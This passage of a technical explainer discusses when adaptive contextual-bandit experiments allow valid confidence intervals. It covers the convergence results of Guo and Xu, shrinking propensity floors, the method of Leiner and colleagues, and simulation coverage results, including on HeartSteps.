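Chance early in a run determines which outcome it reaches. In the second outcome, arm 1 has a propensity of only 1% at context −4, the context with the most influence on the slope. The variance of arm 1's weighted slope due to reward noise alone is about 14 times as large as in the first outcome. Across runs, the weighted estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution around the correct slope.

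The learner's average reward does not reveal the problem. In both outcomes, the learner picks the worse arm in half of cases and loses 0.208 per case, the same as if it tossed a coin. The fitted slopes also fail to describe the population, since neither outcome matches the best linear approximation.

The extent of the damage to confidence intervals is less clear. If each run settles early and the analyst calculates the standard error from that run's own data, the interval widens in the second outcome and may still have the right coverage. For this example, Guo and Xu plot the estimates across runs but not the coverage of such intervals. The two-stage trial is different because half of its data come from before the propensities change.

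Some learners never converge. Guo and Xu prove that ridge estimates cannot converge if the propensities vary smoothly with the estimates and there is no fixed point, meaning that every set of estimates leads to choices whose data produce different estimates. Thompson sampling with two wrong models can fluctuate for a similar reason.

### Which algorithms settle

A learner's assignment rule converges if the estimates on which it bases its choices converge and a small change in these estimates near their limit causes only a small change in the propensities. Guo and Xu verify this for three groups of algorithms, all with a floor:

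- **Bandits that ignore the context.** These include ε-greedy, upper-confidence-bound and Thompson sampling algorithms that track only each arm's average reward. The proof requires a single best arm.
- **Bandits that act on the weighted estimates.** The limit of these estimates does not depend on the assignment rule, which breaks the feedback loop. This group includes an ε-greedy algorithm for which Chen, Lu and Song had already derived confidence intervals under misspecification.
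- **Boltzmann exploration at a high temperature.** This rule gives each arm a propensity proportional to exp(prediction/temperature). With predictions of 0.5 and 0.3, the better arm gets 55% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.1.

The second group is a form of balancing, and it shows that stable choices are not always good. In the example with contexts −4 and 1, a learner that acts on the weighted slopes would always end in the second outcome. Its data would support valid intervals, but the learner would still lose 0.208 per case. Adding an intercept would make the model well specified and remove the loss.

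BLTS also uses weighted estimates, but the convergence result does not cover the version Dimakopoulou and colleagues proposed. That version sets no lower bound on the propensities, clips the weights, and averages propensities over time.

For Boltzmann exploration, the proof requires a temperature far too high for practical use. With two arms, a single feature that is always −1 or 1, expected rewards between −1 and 1, no noise and a 5% floor, the condition in the revised paper requires a temperature of about 9,000, which makes the propensities practically equal. Much lower temperatures can work. In the example with contexts −4 and 1, a calculation without noise gives two stable outcomes at a temperature of 0.1 but only one at a temperature of 1, with a loss of about 0.20 per case.

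### Letting the floor shrink

The June 2026 revision replaces the assumption that the policy converges with a condition on the inverse propensities. An arm's propensity p may tend to zero, provided that 1/p, multiplied by a suitable shrinking factor, converges at each context. The factor can differ between arms, so the learner can explore poor arms less and less. The condition allows a floor on the propensities proportional to t^(−α) for any α below 1.

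The intervals then narrow more slowly. If an arm's propensity falls like t^(−α), the arm's standard error shrinks like T^(−(1−α)/2). Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases with a constant propensity, and 16 times as many with a propensity that falls like 1/√t.

For bandits that ignore the context, Guo and Xu prove that a shrinking floor satisfies the new condition, but they still use a constant floor for Boltzmann exploration with contexts. They argue that the usual reason for reducing exploration over time is weak under misspecification, because less exploration does not by itself bring the learner closer to the best contextual rule.

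### Intervals without convergence

Leiner and colleagues keep the exact inverse propensity weights and multiply each case's whole term in the estimating equation by a matrix that evens out the variance. The matrix depends only on the history before that case, so it does not change the quantity being estimated. Their method does not require the assignment rule to converge.

The variance at each step is hard to estimate because the learner observes only one reward. Leiner and colleagues combine the known propensities with flexible predictions of the mean and variance of the reward for each context and arm. They average these over a separate sample of contexts or, if none is available, over part of the experiment's own data. The predictions must converge to the truth, which is a strong requirement when the reward function is unknown. The proof also requires a constant floor.

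Neither approach is better in general. The method of Guo and Xu needs no separate data and no accurate reward predictions, but it depends on a stable assignment rule. An analyst who receives a finished log cannot change that rule and may be unable to check whether it would converge to the same limit if the experiment were repeated. In tests with partly simulated data on osteoarthritis patients, Leiner and colleagues report that their method kept false positives at the intended rate, while the coverage of existing methods was too low when the model was misspecified.

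### Coverage in simulations

The two versions of the paper by Guo and Xu test the weighted intervals in several artificial environments, including polynomial and neural-network rewards. They also use an environment based on HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial of an app that suggests physical activity. There the quantity of interest is how the accumulated burden of earlier suggestions changes the effect of a new one. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals:

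| Test | Assignment rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial environments, 2025 version | Uniform, Boltzmann or greedy on weighted estimates, 5% floor | Near 95%, but about 90% in some nonlinear cases |
| Artificial environments, 2026 version | Uniform, or Boltzmann with a 5% floor | 93% to 95% |
| Artificial environments, 2026 version | ε-greedy without contexts, shrinking floor | Slightly too low in two environments, too high in one |
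| HeartSteps, 2026 version | All of the 2026 rules, 20% floor where needed | 94.6% to 95.1% |

With 2,500 runs per test in the artificial environments, chance variation is about 0.4 percentage points, so 93% coverage is a small but real shortfall from 95%. In the 2025 version, raising the floor brought coverage much closer to 95%. In the two worst environments in the 2026 version, the variance was 10 to 100 times larger with the shrinking floor than with the other rules.

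The HeartSteps simulation is less realistic than it sounds because it draws each context independently from the pooled records of 37 participants, which removes any dependence between one person's successive decisions. Its standard errors also use the true contexts, which a real analyst would not have. Guo and Xu give another standard error formula for real data.

For a policy's average reward, the weighted intervals, those of Bibaut and colleagues, and those of Zhan and colleagues all had coverage close to the nominal level. The weighted estimates had lower variance in two of the five environments and about the same variance in the other three. These comparisons used data from Boltzmann exploration, so they do not show how the methods compare when the assignment rule does not settle.

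### Planning the experiment for later analysis

An experimenter who wants confidence intervals afterwards should avoid rules that switch abruptly between arms when the estimates change slightly. A smoother rule may lose little reward if the reward model is poor, as in the example with contexts −4 and 1, but it loses more if the model is good. Propensities also need a floor, because a smooth rule can make them tiny when predictions differ widely. A floor alone is not enough, since LinUCB had one and still split into two outcomes.

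The floor should be high enough to give the precision that the experiment needs. If an arm stays at a floor of 1% in every context for 10,000 cases, it gets about 100 observations, and the standard error of its average reward is 10% of the standard deviation of the rewards. A floor of 5% lowers this to 4.5%, and a floor of 20% lowers it to 2.2%.

In the misinformation experiment in Kenya and Nigeria, the floor of 1/400 guaranteed only about six observations per treatment among the roughly 2,400 participants assigned adaptively in the first stage. The initial uniform batch added nearly 60 per treatment. Such a batch can thus supply most of the data on arms the learner later neglects, as long as the early participants resemble the later ones.
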